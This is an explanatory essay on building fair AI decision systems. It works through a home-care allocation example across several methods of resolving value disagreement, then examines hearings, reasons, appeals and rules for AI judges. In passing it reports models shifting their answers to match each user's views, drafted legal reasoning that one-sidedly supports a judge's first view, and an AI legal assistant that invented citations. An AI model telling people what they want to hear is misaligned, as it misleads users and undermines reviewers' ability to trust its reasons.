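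Language can also mislead a model about which law applies. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) compares answers to English and Chinese prompts and warns that a model may treat a user's language as a sign of where the user lives. Its comparison cannot isolate the effect of language, because translation changes the wording and companies may add hidden instructions for different regions. In the hiring case, if a rejected applicant in Germany asked in Chinese whether the company's test was lawful, a confident answer based on Chinese law could persuade her to drop a good claim.

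## How one system could deal with disagreement about fairness

Suppose a country with a mainland and an island uses one computer system to allocate home care. The budget has 20 hours a week left, and two people have applied for them. Olive cannot wash, dress or cook without help, but she worked abroad for most of her life and has paid little into the care scheme. Frank can do these things slowly and with some pain. He has paid in for forty years and used to drive the volunteer ambulance. Most islanders think care should go to whoever needs it most, while most mainlanders think it should go first to people who have contributed. Nobody disputes the facts about Olive and Frank, so more data would not settle who should get the hours.

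There are at least five ways to build a system for such a country, and they give the hours to different people.

### Applying the local standard

The system could apply the standard of the place where the applicants live. Olive would then get all 20 hours on the island, and Frank would get them on the mainland. Identical applicants would get different answers depending on where they live, but this is not noise if the law treats residence as relevant. Using local standards also respects the people who pay for the care and live under the rule, because each community can change its own rule without asking the other.

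AI developers have tools that could help one system deal with disagreement about fairness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that steer a model towards a particular group's preferences using a little information about that group. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes Modular Pluralism, a design that connects a general model to several small ones, each representing a culture or set of values. Engineers can add another community without retraining the general model. *CommunityBench* (2026) tests how well models align with particular communities instead of with people in general.

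The first problem arises when people move across borders. If Frank retires to the island, his forty years of contributions will count for much less. Olive could lose her care by moving to the mainland to be near her daughter.

Communities also contain minorities. Perhaps 40% of mainlanders agree with the islanders and have to live under a rule they think is unfair. The system could recognise smaller communities, such as villages or religious groups, but Olive and Frank might then belong to different ones while applying for the same hours. At the extreme, each person would be a separate community. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can represent many views across a population and still tell each user what that user wants to hear. In small tests on disputed values, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o both shifted readily towards the user's opinion and were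 poor at revising their answers for principled reasons. A care system that did the same could tell Olive that need comes first and Frank that contribution does, when it has only 20 hours to give.

The worst problem arises when a local rule is unjust. If the mainland had barred an ethnic minority from paying into the scheme for decades, ranking people by contributions would continue the exclusion. To reject such a rule, the system would need a standard that is not local.

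### Enforcing a shared minimum

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls suggested that people with opposed religions and philosophies could accept the same basic political principles, each for their own reasons. He called this an overlapping consensus. An islander who thinks need matters most might say nobody should go unwashed for days. A mainlander might agree because no fellow citizen should be treated that way, whatever she has paid. The system could therefore guarantee anyone in Olive's condition 8 hours a week wherever she lives. The other 12 hours would go to her on the island but to Frank on the mainland.

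The European Court of Human Rights has worked roughly like this for fifty years. It holds 46 countries to one convention but gives each a "margin of appreciation", a range within which it accepts the national authorities' judgment. The classic case is *Handyside v. the United Kingdom* (1976), about a handbook for schoolchildren that had a section on sex. The book circulated freely in most member states, but an English court convicted its publisher. The European Court held by thirteen votes to one that the conviction did not breach his freedom of expression. It reasoned that countries differ on what protecting morals requires, and that other countries' tolerance of the book did not make the English decision wrong.

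Spielmann (2013), then the court's president, explained in *Allowing the Right Margin* that states have little or no margin over torture, slavery or the right to life. The margin is narrow when a restriction affects an important part of someone's identity, and wide for social and economic policy or when European countries disagree. The Council of Europe's *Relevant human rights and principles* adds that when there is not enough of a benefit for everyone, a state may choose the criteria for allocating it, provided they are not arbitrary or discriminatory. The island's rule and the mainland's would probably both be allowed.

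In March 2026, the European Court of Human Rights decided a similar conflict between need and contribution in *D.A. and R.A. v. the United Kingdom*. The UK caps the benefits a household can receive, but claimants can escape the cap by working at least 16 hours a week. A lone mother with a child under two argued that this was much harder for her because, unlike parents of older children, she got no free childcare. The government said the cap was fair to taxpayers. The court agreed that her situation was significantly different from that of most people under the cap, but it asked only whether the government's choice was "manifestly without reasonable foundation". It unanimously found no breach. Parliament had considered and rejected an exemption for parents like her, and extra payments were available for hard cases.

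Graham and Sandner (2026), in *DA and RA v the United Kingdom*, object that the court never properly weighed the harm to these families against the government's aims, or considered whether a less harmful policy would have worked. Their criticism points to the main weakness of a shared minimum. A minimum low enough for everyone to accept may do little for Olive, but guaranteeing her 16 of the 20 hours would give the islanders almost everything they argued for. Even a guarantee of 8 hours relies on a principle about need, and a mainlander who thinks Frank has earned all 20 would have to give something up.

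People can also disagree about whether a consensus exists. Spielmann describes a case against Ireland in which there seemed to be strong agreement across Europe that abortion should be easier to access than Irish law allowed. The court reasoned that countries did not agree about the status of the embryo, and left Ireland's margin wide. Six judges thought this departed from the court's usual method. The islanders and mainlanders likewise agree that the care scheme should be fair but disagree about whether need comes first, so whether they have a consensus depends on the wording of the question.

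### Combining everyone's judgments

Instead of looking for existing agreement, the system could collect everyone's opinions and combine them. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this has limits. Suppose at least two people each rank at least three options, and a rule turns their rankings into a single ranking for society. It would be reasonable to want four things from the rule:

1. It works whatever rankings people submit, and never produces a cycle in which society prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.
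2. If everyone prefers A to B, so does society.
3. Society's choice between A and B depends only on how people rank A against B.
4. No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule can do all four. Majority voting can fail to avoid cycles, as it does if the country divides into three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
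| Need first | All to Olive | Split | All to Frank |
| Contribution first, and ten hours is too few to help anyone | All to Frank | All to Olive | Split |
| Sharing first | Split | All to Frank | All to Olive |

Two-thirds prefer giving all the hours to Olive over splitting them, two-thirds prefer splitting them over giving them all to Frank, and two-thirds prefer giving them all to Frank over giving them all to Olive. Whichever option the system chooses, a majority prefers another one.

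A points system avoids the cycle but lets an irrelevant option change the result. Suppose each voter gives two points to a first choice and one to a second. Three voters rank Olive first, Frank second and the split last, while two rank Frank first, the split second and Olive last. Frank beats Olive by 7 points to 6. If the council withdraws the split, which nobody put first, Olive wins by three votes to two.

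Arrow's theorem assumes that people only rank their options, so one way around it is to ask how strongly they feel. One team in an OpenAI grant programme let participants distribute voting tokens among statements. But someone has to decide whether a token means as much to one voter as to another. Several teams in the programme also found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day, so the answer may depend on when a developer asks.

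The best-known attempt to write AI rules from public input is by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. They asked 1,002 American adults, a sample representative by age, gender, income and region, what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed statements and cast 38,252 votes on them, and 275 statements remained after the researchers had removed duplicates and unusable ones. A program then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement by

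consensus = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

This protects a smaller group, because a statement that almost all its members reject scores close to zero, however popular it is with the larger group. The cut-off was about 0.72, so a statement equally popular in both groups needed about 85% support in each.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's rules and an otherwise identical one on the rules the AI company Anthropic had written for its own models. The two were about equally good at language and mathematics, and the model with the public's rules showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, which suggests that the public can write usable rules.

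The consensus formula would not help Olive or Frank, though. Suppose the two groups resembled the islanders and the mainlanders. The statement "care should go to those who need it most" might win 95% of one group and 40% of the other. It would fail with a score of 0.38, and the opposite statement would fail in the same way. "Decisions should be fair" would pass easily. The resulting rules would omit what people disagree about, and the model would have to settle it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They did not ask the public how to trade conflicting principles against each other, and left that to the model.

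The formula also protects only the groups that the sorting finds. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule. *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 987 Americans on whether they would rather have a welfare claim decided by a public servant or by an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more people. About a fifth of them claimed welfare themselves. A simple average would give the people who didn't claim welfare about four times the weight of the claimants, who could wrongly lose the money.

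OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a more international exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. Their preferences matched the company's written rules, as one of its own models interpreted them, about 80% of the time. OpenAI's staff then decided which suggestions to adopt. They did not check the final changes with the participants and left disagreements among the participants for later research.

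A system could instead preserve the disagreement. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that training a model on average preferences erases legitimate differences between groups. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) therefore tries to make the spread of a model's answers match the spread of human values. If 60% of people would choose Olive, the model would choose her about 60% of the time. This is informative when somebody asks what people think, but it would allocate care by lottery, and the system might give Frank the hours if someone ran the same file again. The abstract of a talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, uses Broome's theory to defend some randomness in such decisions, but Broome would set the chances by the strength of Olive's and Frank's claims, not by how many people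 would choose each of them.

### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

Voters who expect to need care soon may vote differently from other voters. Rawls's veil of ignorance would remove this self-interest by having people choose principles without knowing whether they will be Olive or Frank. Suppose the choosers rate each person's life from 0 to 100. With help, Olive would be clean and fed but still mostly stuck at home, while Frank could go out and see friends.

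| Who gets the hours | Olive's life | Frank's life | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olive | 40 | 50 | 40 | 45 |
| Frank | 25 | 80 | 25 | 52.5 |

Putting the worst off first, as Rawls expected, means helping Olive. He argued that the choosers have no basis for estimating their chances of being either person and cannot undo the choice if it turns out badly, so they would care more about avoiding an intolerable life than about improving a decent one. Harsanyi's reason for expecting the opposite was that someone who knows nothing about the odds should treat them as equal and maximise expected welfare:

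expected welfare = (1/n) × (u₁ + … + uₙ)

where u₁ to uₙ are the welfare levels of the n people the chooser might turn out to be. This is just the average, so Harsanyi's choosers would help Frank. They would do so because he gains more from the hours, and not because he has earned them.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel applied the veil of ignorance to AI. He expected the choosers to pick different principles for different kinds of system, and to lean towards principles that favour the worst off. A strong version of such a principle would count an AI system as aligned with human values only if it benefited the poorest people in the world.

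Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested people's choices in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a small bonus, and was randomly given a good or bad field. The other three players were bots, although in most of the studies the participants thought they were people. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would help the players with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping the players with the best fields. Some chose before learning which field they had, and others afterwards.

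In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil (plausible range 2.7 to 37.6). In the next three studies, they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. In the fifth, the researchers showed charts of the outcomes but called the options only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil had no significant effect. So describing the options in words seems to matter, which gives some power to whoever writes the descriptions.

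Weidinger and colleagues then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In the second study, among people who had first chosen to help the worst off and would now lose by it, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. This comparison somewhat overstates the veil's effect, because the people who had known their position had also known that they would benefit, so many of them probably made the first choice out of self-interest.

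The reasons participants gave suggest that they thought more about fairness than risk. In the first study, whether someone mentioned fairness explained about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, while attitudes to risk explained 6.5%. But people still favoured the worst off when they knew that the other players were bots, which could hardly be treated unfairly. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of at most £1.50, whereas Rawls's argument depends on the danger of an intolerable life.

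More importantly for Frank, nobody in the game had earned a good field. The studies show that many people will help those with bad luck, which most mainlanders might also accept, but they do not test whether people would put need before forty years of contributions. A mainlander could also object to the veil itself, because it makes choosers forget what Frank has done. Neuman reports a similar objection from critics of Rawls, that people who have to forget their race may also have to forget what racism does. Both objections are that the veil hides something relevant to justice along with the bias.

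### Weighing the theories by credence

A designer who is unsure whether need or contribution matters more could act on that uncertainty. A credence is a degree of confidence in a theory, and a choiceworthiness score says how good an option is according to that theory. The system would choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

EC(option) = C₁ × W₁(option) + … + Cₙ × Wₙ(option)

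where C is the credence in each theory and W is the score the theory gives the option. Suppose the designer has 60% credence in the need theory and 40% in the contribution theory, and scores the options from 0 to 10.

| Option | Need theory (60%) | Contribution theory (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to Olive | 10 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Ten hours each | 7 | 6 | 6.6 |
| All to Frank | 0 | 10 | 4.0 |

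The split wins because it scores fairly well under both theories, although it ranks first under neither. A system that followed only the more probable theory would have given Frank nothing. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) also presents Bogosian's argument for weighing theories, which is that with so many competing positions, a machine that relies on only one is unlikely to be relying on the right one.

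However, the table assumes that a point means the same in both theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) compares the problem to adding scores in "utils" to scores in "micro-utils". If the contribution theory's scores were three times as large, Frank's option would be worth 12 and the split 11.4, so Frank would get all the hours. If they were half as large, Olive would get all the hours. Rescaling the scores changes the result without changing the credences or how either theory ranks the options.

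Scoring options from 0 to 10 under every theory fixes an exchange rate between the theories, but it assumes that the stakes are equally high under each theory in every case. There may be no correct rate, because the theories may not be comparable. The system could instead treat each theory's ranking of the options as a vote, weighted by credence, but Arrow's theorem would apply again. It could also rank the theories themselves. The planning system in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) lets people put one moral theory ahead of another, so that the lower one is used only to break ties. Ranking need first would give Olive everything, but an islander could reach that result without a computer.

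*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) criticises expected choiceworthiness because an improbable theory can determine the outcome if it assigns extreme enough scores. Suppose the designer has 1% credence in a theory that treats Frank's contributions as a sacred promise and gives his option a score of 1,000. That adds 10 points to his option's total, which is more than the total for either alternative.

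### Choosing between the methods

Each method gives a definite answer only after someone has made another judgment about fairness.

| Method | Who gets the hours | What someone has to judge first |
|---|---|---|
| Local standard | Olive on the island, Frank on the mainland | Whether a local majority may bind everyone who lives there |
| Shared minimum | Olive gets all 20 on the island and 8 on the mainland | How high the minimum is |
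| Combined opinions | Depends on the voting rule | Who votes, and how to count the votes |
| Veil of ignorance | Olive for Rawls, Frank for Harsanyi | Which facts people should forget, and how cautious they should be |
| Credences | Ten hours each, on one choice of units | How credible each theory is, and how to compare their scores |

A mainlander who read the table could support whichever method favours Frank. The country could vote on the method, but people could also dispute the voting rule. This looks like an infinite regress, in which every fair decision requires an earlier fair decision.

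The regress would be vicious if nobody could justify a decision without first justifying every decision above it, but people seldom demand that of one another. Courts apply rules of evidence without deriving them from more basic principles, and reconsider a rule when somebody gives a reason to doubt it. Similarly, islanders and mainlanders who disagree about Olive might both accept that their elected parliament should choose the method, rather than a software company. That agreement would be enough to run the system, but it would not prove that parliament chose correctly, and a realist about fairness could still say that it had not.

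Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue in *A matter of principle?* that in a diverse society, the way AI systems operate must be justified to the people it affects, so developers should align those systems with principles that come from a fair process. Schuster and Kilov (2025) examine three current methods in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*: crowdsourcing, training on human feedback and written constitutions. They conclude that where people reasonably disagree, all three give too little reason to think a model's answer is right and too little political legitimacy to impose it. The two views are compatible, since there could be a fair process that no developer uses yet.

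People may not agree on a process. If the mainland has always outvoted the island, islanders have little reason to accept parliament's choice, and another procedure won't help if they distrust it too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests that people can sometimes reach an agreement they regard as fair by compensating whoever loses. Parliament could give Olive the hours and put Frank first for the next ones. He might accept this without agreeing that need comes before contribution.

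Someone will make the choice anyway, because the hours go to Olive, to Frank or to nobody. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) examined two datasets in which people judged which of a model's answers was better. When principles conflicted, these people put one ahead of another without saying so, and the paper compares them to judges who never have to give reasons. If parliament does not decide between need and contribution, a few such people may decide for both the island and the mainland, and neither Olive nor Frank would know whom to ask for an explanation.

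## What is owed to the person being judged

Suppose parliament orders that care hours go to whoever needs them most. A computer applies this rule to every applicant without error, so Olive gets the hours and Frank gets a one-line letter refusing him. The decision is correct and consistent, but Frank could still complain that nobody asked him anything, the letter gives no reasons, he cannot appeal, and no person admits to having made the decision.

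### What a machine could provide

The legal theorist Lon Fuller argued in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) that adjudication differs from other ways of making decisions because the affected person can present evidence and arguments for a decision in their favour. A hearing can change the result, for example if Frank explains that he has fallen twice since his assessment. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that a hearing shows respect, because it treats the person as someone with their own view of how the law applies to them.

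A language model can read Frank's statement and change its answer. An auditor could check whether the statement made a difference by running his file again without it, which nobody can do with a judge. The main danger is that models respond to skilful advocacy as well as to facts, so hearings might favour articulate applicants. Whether a machine can show respect is harder to settle. If respect requires a listener who understands Frank, the answer depends on whether machines understand anything. But if the process only has to take his argument into account, a machine could do better than an official who has already made up his mind.

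The reasons Frank demands are the considerations that actually led to the decision. A rule system can print the rule and the answers that triggered it. A language model can write a persuasive explanation, but nothing guarantees that it matches what produced the decision. Having a person sign the explanation may not help. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the time for each ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each draft and either sign or revise it. A referee who spent five minutes on a case might sign reasons she had not reached herself.

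In Shenzhen, China, judges decide a case first, then a language model drafts the reasoning and the judges revise it. The researchers Liu and Li worry that these drafts selectively support the judge's first view, according to *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026), an evidence review commissioned by the Nuffield Foundation. A judge who writes her own reasons may discover that she cannot justify her decision, and having a model draft them removes that check.

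Judges' written reasons are not always the real ones either. The seventeen federal judges who wrongly avoided the Kansas damages cap in South Dakota never mentioned it, though it may have influenced some of them. With a machine, an auditor can at least change the fact behind a stated reason and see whether the decision changes. If Frank's letter said he was refused because he can dress himself, the auditor could change that answer and run the file again.

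An appeal depends more on the institution than on the first decision-maker. Frank needs to know the grounds for the decision, and he needs a reviewer who can change it and does not share the original error. A second copy of the same model would share that error. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to regulation of the systems as a whole. Commercial secrecy can defeat such a right. The Nation objects that nobody can examine a proprietary system's reasoning or argue against it on appeal, while its owner can change the system in secret. A government could avoid this by refusing to buy systems that it cannot open to inspection.

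Answerability is the hardest demand for a machine to meet. An answerable decision-maker has to defend the decision and can suffer consequences for making it badly. A model can produce a defence, but dismissal or disgrace would mean nothing to any system now in use. The agency that runs the model can answer for it instead, if the law names a responsible official and gives that official the time and power to change results. Frank could then blame the official, who might never have seen his file.

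### How fair people think AI judges are

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested how much a hearing and an understandable decision make AI judges seem fairer. American adults read about a man called John Smith who, depending on the version, wants a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a short sentence for manslaughter. He loses in every version. A human or an algorithm decides, with or without a hearing, and the decision is either easy or hard to understand. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair.

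| Average change in fairness rating | All three cases (1,710 people) | Bail only (5,086 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Hearing instead of none | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Understandable decision instead of an obscure one | +0.31 | +0.30 |

Together, a hearing and an understandable decision raised fairness ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowered them, so an algorithm that offered both seemed about as fair as a human who offered neither. But the two features raised ratings of human judges by a similar amount, so a human who offered both was still rated fairer than an algorithm that did. An "understandable" decision meant that John could follow a flowchart and see how much each factor had counted. The experiments did not test whether giving him a written justification would help.

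The researchers also asked why people preferred human judges. They estimated that beliefs about accuracy explained 29% of the gap in the bail experiment and beliefs about thoroughness 27%. The belief that the judge understood John's perspective explained 12%, and the belief that he had a chance to speak only 2%. If these estimates are right, better evidence of accuracy might narrow the gap. But they are valid only if no unmeasured attitude affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. For example, someone who dislikes computers might rate an algorithm as both inaccurate and unfair.

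The type of case mattered more than the type of judge. In the paper, people gave a fairness score of about 4.4 to an algorithm that gave John the maximum sentence for manslaughter, and about 3.6 to a human arbitrator who refused him a refund. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. People may also have been partly rating the result, because they thought John deserved his money back.

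British research found that people may object even when AI only assists a judge. Sargeant describes two experiments by Tomlinson and colleagues on tribunals that hear benefit appeals. Among people who read that AI summarised the case papers, 21.7% agreed that the process ensured fairness, compared with 57.9% of those who read about the usual process. In the other experiment, where AI recorded and summarised the hearing, the figures were 14.5% and 23.3%. The usual process scored very differently in the two experiments, so the descriptions people read probably had a large effect.

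These attitudes are not universal. Respondents in a survey of 2,246 Kenyans saw a judge's decision as about equally legitimate whether a human or an AI clerk had supplied the legal analysis. In Germany, members of the public became more willing to accept algorithms in sentencing after they read about unequal sentences, but judges, who already knew about the inequality, did not. People's opinion of a machine seems to depend partly on their opinion of the institution it would replace.

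Perceived fairness matters because people who think a process is fair may be more likely to obey the result, although Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, notes that other researchers have challenged the evidence for this. Treating people in ways they find respectful also matters in itself. But perceived fairness is poor evidence that a process is fair. In an American study that Sargeant describes, fifteen people's average trust in an AI legal assistant rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6 after they used it, even though it invented case citations and referred people to the wrong jurisdiction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a cynical designer could offer hearings that change nothing and explanations that are soothing but false. Such a hearing would wrong Frank even if it satisfied him.

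### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that people have no general right to a human decision. People design and maintain every automated system, so humans are always involved to some extent. A meaningful right would have to guarantee that a person reviews the case after the machine decides it, and Huq finds no convincing general justification for that.

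The most obvious justification for requiring a human decision is accuracy. Huq replies that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do, and that human review can add errors. Two studies found that predictions became less accurate when probation officers overrode risk scores. He also doubts that human decisions protect dignity better. An overworked official may judge a claimant hastily, expose her failings in public or simply dislike her, and some claimants would rather deal with something impersonal. A person might hope for mercy from a human, but nobody has a right to it.

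Huq's hardest case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Taylor could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and the error was found only when a conscientious person looked into it. Huq objects that a right of review would also let some people with bad claims appeal and win, and that wealth or education might be a better predictor of who appeals than the merits of the claim. He would rather improve the system for everyone than correct its errors one case at a time.

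An example shows when this objection holds. Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applications for care, 100 of them wrongly. A human reviewer reverses 80% of the wrong refusals she sees and 20% of the correct ones. If she reviews all 1,000, she corrects 80 errors and makes 180 new ones. If only 150 people appeal, 60 of whom were wrongly refused, she corrects 48 errors and makes 18. With this reviewer, appeals reduce the number of errors whenever more than a fifth of the people who appeal were wrongly refused.

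The result also depends on how bad each error is. If wrongly refusing care is four times as bad as wrongly granting it, even reviewing all 1,000 cases is worthwhile, because 80 corrections count as much as 320 mistaken awards, and the review makes only 180. Huq points out that mistaken awards also harm people, since the money could have gone to someone in need. For example, if only 20 hours of care are left and Frank is awarded them by mistake, Olive can't have them.

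Huq therefore refutes the claim that human review always improves decisions, but he does not show that review usually makes them worse. In Dane County, the judge made fewer errors than the risk tool's recommendations would have produced. Huq prefers to improve the whole system, but this also depends on someone noticing its faults. Appeals like Taylor's are one way to find them, and Huq accepts that individual reviews might help diagnose wider problems.

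He also limits his argument to decisions that an agency makes often and has enough past data on, such as welfare, bail and sentencing decisions. This excludes many questions that now go to trial. He proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports insisting on better decisions, whether people or machines make them, and suggests that the public's preference for humans may fade.

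### Reciprocity, responsibility and democratic control

Defenders of human judges can accept everything Huq writes about accuracy and still think it matters who decides. The philosopher John Tasioulas argues partly from reciprocity. A human judge is a fellow citizen who lives under the same law and can take responsibility for applying it. The official who refuses Frank will grow old too, and may one day depend on the same rule. This is an attractive ideal, but many real judges fall short of it, including American immigration judges, who will almost certainly never have to apply for asylum.

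Lord Sumption objects to machine judges partly on moral grounds. Scottish Legal News reports that he thinks a judge needs to empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) similarly argue that flaws in human decisions don't mean machines must be an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. But empathy can also make judges less consistent, since they may feel more of it for people like themselves. The moral objection seems strongest for criminal punishment, which partly expresses a community's blame, because few people would think a computer could blame them on the community's behalf. Setting a level of home care expresses no blame, so a machine's lack of moral feeling matters less there.

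Democratic control can be an argument for AI judges as well as against them. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber (2026) imagines a republic where elected legislators write the laws and a state-run language model, Judge.AI, applies them. Citizens could ask the model in advance whether something would be legal. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a law, ought to welcome this. If a judge's own values influence decisions, replacing the judge might give voters more control over the law.

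Paar (2026) replies that AI is structurally incompatible with judicial decision-making, and that no adjustment will change this. A society that wanted AI judges would have to rethink what courts are for in a democracy. One purpose of courts is to rule against the government. A government can already pressure judges by appointing and dismissing them, as it has in the American immigration courts, but only one judge at a time. If it controlled Judge.AI, it could change every verdict in the country with a single update. A legislature could require public notice and independent approval for each update, but people would then have to trust whoever approved it.

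### Where institutions have drawn the line

*The right to human decision* (2026) lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among the many governments that already endorse some form of human review. The best-known provision is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. With some exceptions, it gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* notes that the law gives no guidance on how to judge the quality of human review.

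The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI as high-risk if it helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. The same applies to similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, but not to purely administrative tasks such as anonymising judgments. The Act's preamble, which is not binding in itself, adds that humans must still make the final decisions. The duties for high-risk systems, which include human oversight, were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

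India's Supreme Court has proposed stricter limits on AI, despite a backlog of more than 56 million cases. *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) reports that the court published draft regulations for consultation in June 2026 that would keep AI "strictly subservient to human judgment". Courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research, but not to decide cases, pass sentence, assess a witness's credibility or score anyone's risk, and no authority could relax these bans. Under the draft, a tool like the Public Safety Assessment would therefore be unlawful in India even if it only advised a judge.

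China gives AI a larger role but also leaves the decision to a judge. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court in 2020 requires judges to search for similar past cases in certain situations, such as when the law has no clear rule. If a party relies on one of the court's official guiding cases, the judge must respond to it in the written reasons, so litigants can argue about consistency. In 2022 the court added that AI may assist judges but must not decide in their place, however advanced the technology becomes.

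Private arbitration has gone further, because the parties can agree to it. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for documents-only construction disputes. The system analyses the claims and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it. Two building firms that choose this to save money have little reason to complain, but Frank cannot take his claim to another care service.

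British and American courts mostly allow AI to assist. Scotland's courts service has said it will not consider using AI for any judicial decision. In England, a tax tribunal judge disclosed in 2025 that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents but had made every evaluation himself. In February 2026, an American federal appeals court commented on a trial judge's discussion of using AI in his work. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reports that the appeals court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

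All of these arrangements rely on a person to check the machine, but there is little public evidence on how well the tools or the checks work. Sargeant found 45 AI tools in or close to the British justice system, most of which do supporting work such as transcription and search. Thirty-eight had no published evaluation results, including one whose evaluation was still in progress. Of the 27 tools already in use, 22 had no public evaluation. Developers said that a person reviews the output of 17 tools and that nobody reviews the output of 10, but were unclear about the other 18. Sargeant found no British study of how an AI-assisted process had affected the people whose cases it handled, and no evaluation of whether human oversight works in practice.
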